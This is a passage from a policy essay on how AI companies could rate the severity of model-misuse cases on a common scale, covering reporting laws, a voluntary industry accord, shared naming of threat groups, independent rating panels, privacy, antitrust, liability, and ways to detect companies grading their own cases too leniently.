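The European report would be easier to extend. The Commission published a template for it in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Companies already have to report the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and what they do not yet know. The Commission would need to add autonomy, uplift against a fixed baseline, and separate statements of likelihood and confidence. But the code does not require companies to publish these reports,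 so readers of threat reports would benefit only if the AI Office released the ratings.

A US federal standard could replace some of the state forms. All three state laws let a company comply by meeting a federal reporting standard that the state has accepted as equivalent. Illinois would also require the federal standard to include independent audits.

### The voluntary route

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House has preferred agreements with AI companies over regulation. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

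The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

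None of these commitments mentions threat reports or severity. The auditors could still be useful, because they will be outsiders with some access to each company. A company could ask its auditor to rate a sample of misuse cases without seeing the company's grades. That would show whether the grades were repeatable, but if six auditors used six different scales, severity still couldn't be compared across companies, so the companies would have to agree on a record first.

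AI companies already have a place to discuss a common standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The Forum described what members could share but didn't explain how to grade it. Members can warn one another about an attacker without agreeing on how severe the attack was, so this sharing can work well even if their public reports remain impossible to compare.

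### How Microsoft and CrowdStrike matched their names

Security companies had a similar problem with the names of hacking groups. Microsoft calls one Russian group Midnight Blizzard, CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear, and Google's Mandiant calls it APT29. A defender who reads a report from each company may think that three groups are attacking.

In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that they would map their names for threat groups to each other while keeping their own naming systems. Their analysts compared what each company knew about a group, decided whether the two names referred to the same people, and published the matches. By the time of the announcement they had settled the names of more than 80 groups, and Google and Palo Alto Networks were due to contribute.

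This was an achievement for two competitors, and it took no new law or institution. They reconciled 80 names, but that count doesn't measure whether defenders responded faster.

Analysts can look for evidence that two names refer to the same group. This method will not work for severity scores, because there is no one thing that both a Breakout Scale category and an ARiES score refer to. AI companies could still use it to match cases. A public list could show which of their reports describe the same actor or operation, and outsiders could then compare the companies' judgements directly.

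Microsoft attributes the Russian hotel campaign to one part of Midnight Blizzard, while Anthropic's name GTG-20006 covers a wider set of attacks. A list matching companies' names for threat groups should therefore distinguish "same", "part of" and "overlaps with", and give a probability range for each match. OpenAI and Anthropic could begin with A2Z, which OpenAI has already linked to a case in one of Anthropic's reports.

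### Possible hosts

Four kinds of organisation could run the rest of the procedure.

| Host | What it could see | Who would trust it | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Cases that members choose to share | Mainly its members | Only what members agree to in a contract |
| Government institute | Voluntary submissions, and perhaps secret intelligence | Its own government and allies | Usually nothing, unless a law gives it powers |
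| MITRE | Cases that companies submit | Security teams that use ATT&CK | Nothing |
| Independent panel | Redacted records, and original files by agreement | Outsiders, if its funding is independent | Only what a contract or law provides |

An industry body could start soonest, because the companies already talk to one another there. But the companies being rated would also pay its staff and approve its rules, so critics who already suspect that threat reports are advertising would have little reason to trust its ratings.

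A government institute could add evidence that no company has, such as intelligence on who employs a group of hackers. But foreign readers might doubt some of its grades, such as an American institute's grade for a Chinese operation, especially if the institute never graded an American operation. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have mostly worked with companies through voluntary agreements.

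Regulators have more power. The Commission's authority to demand information and access to models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for later ones. These powers help only with incidents the law covers, and New York's law excludes nearly every case discussed here.

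MITRE has the most relevant experience, since security teams worldwide already use ATT&CK. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE. These would give companies common terms for what a model did, but not a severity scale. MITRE also launched a scheme in 2024 for companies to exchange anonymised accounts of incidents, though it focuses on attacks against AI systems. MITRE's dependence on government contracts is a risk. In April 2025, funding for its public list of software flaws nearly ran out before the American government extended it.

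An independent panel would be the most credible judge of disputed grades, and the Illinois audit rules are a good model for one. They forbid the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Auditors see unredacted material, but the company can require them to read it on its premises and can restrict their notes.

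The European code is stricter about independence and rules out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. A panel that relied on fees from OpenAI and Anthropic might fail that test. New York's approach is one way around this. Its office will charge every large developer a share of the office's costs, so no single company can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

No host in the table combines broad access, wide trust and legal power, so dividing the work would make sense. MITRE could maintain the definitions and the list of matched cases, a panel could re-rate a sample and publish the results, and regulators could decide which cases companies must submit. A trial could start without the regulators, since two companies and six raters would be enough to test whether the record works.

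### Privacy, secrecy and timing

The transcripts behind a case contain other people's information, including data stolen from victims. They may also contain the work of customers whose access keys an attacker stole.

Raters can do most of their work without transcripts. To judge autonomy, they need to know which steps the model carried out and where a person intervened, not whose email the model read. A company could therefore send the panel a redacted record, but it might remove a fact that would have changed the grade. To test for this, a few panel members could rate some cases on the company's premises using the full files, while others rated the redacted versions. If the two sets of grades differed consistently, the company would be removing too much. California and New York already require companies to describe and justify redactions in their published safety documents, and to keep the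 originals for five years. The same rule could apply to misuse records.

The need to keep sources secret mainly affects attribution. If Anthropic explained exactly how it knew that GTG-1002 worked for the Chinese state, the group could avoid leaving the same evidence next time. Some of the evidence may also have come from a government or another company that forbids publication. Anthropic could name the type of evidence, such as payment records or shared servers, and let a trusted intermediary confirm that it had seen the details. Readers would still have to trust the intermediary, but they would no longer depend on the company's word alone.

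Publishing too early can warn attackers who are still under investigation and produce bad ratings. Anthropic spent ten days mapping GTG-1002, so a five-day deadline counted from detection would have expired about halfway through. The European code deals with this by allowing an incomplete first report, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A severity procedure could do the same in private. The company would submit its initial rating to the intermediary, which would publish both the initial and final ratings once the investigation ended. The delay would protect the investigation, and readers could still see whether the company had revised its rating.

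### Competition law and liability

Competing companies that meet to discuss customers and safety rules have to be careful about antitrust law. A common severity scale doesn't involve prices, but a discussion of cases could drift into which customers to refuse or which products to delay. The companies might also agree to keep severity grades low, which would mislead buyers.

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law added an explicit exemption, but Congress made it temporary and let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Both the statement and the law dealt with cybersecurity, so they offer less reassurance to companies that want to compare influence operations. An intermediary would reduce the antitrust risk, because each company could send it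 cases without seeing its rivals' unpublished ones. Limiting the exchange to past cases and letting any developer use the scale would also help.

Liability is harder to remove. A record stating that a model "executed" a break-in would be useful evidence for a victim's lawyer. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice. The three American states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption would not cover a record a company gave to a private panel, and it may not keep a document out of a lawsuit.

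A legislature could explicitly protect severity records, for example by barring courts from treating a grade as an admission. The protection should cover the grade but not the underlying facts, or companies could hide evidence of negligence by putting it in a record. All three state laws already ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. A similar exemption for misuse grades would protect an analyst who made an honest mistake. Independent ratings made at the time would also help a company show that its grade was reasonable.

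### The reward for rating high or low

Under a common scale, companies would still have commercial reasons to rate a case low or high. Regulation would give them another reason to rate cases low if the rating determined whether they had to file a report.

Suppose a new rule made every case at autonomy level 4 or above reportable. If a company graded 50 cases at level 3 and 50 at level 4 the year before the rule, then 80 at level 3 and 20 at level 4 the year after, it might be grading cases lower to avoid reporting them, or attackers' behavior might have changed. The panel could find out by re-rating a sample of the level 3 cases from both years with the dates removed.

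More generally, with enough cases, the panel could publish the average difference between a company's grades and the panel's. Suppose the company's grades average half a level below the panel's, and the differences for individual cases have a standard deviation of one level. With 25 cases, the standard error is 1 ÷ √25, or 0.2, so the 95 percent range for the company's true gap is about 0.1 to 0.9 levels. With only four cases, the standard error is 0.5 and the range is −0.5 to 1.5 levels, too wide to show whether the company grades leniently.

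The panel would have to draw the sample itself from a list of every operation the company had stopped, because a company that chose its own cases could submit the ones it had graded most carefully. The company could still leave a case off the list, and probably only a whistleblower, a victim or another company's report would expose the omission.

Companies that publish nothing are the hardest problem for a voluntary standard. With no severe cases on record, they could look safer than companies that reported honestly. Groups that grade AI companies could help by giving credit for keeping complete records and passing outside checks, however severe the cases, and by marking a company with no records as "unknown". Even a law requiring every developer to take part would miss attacks run on local models, because no company has the logs.
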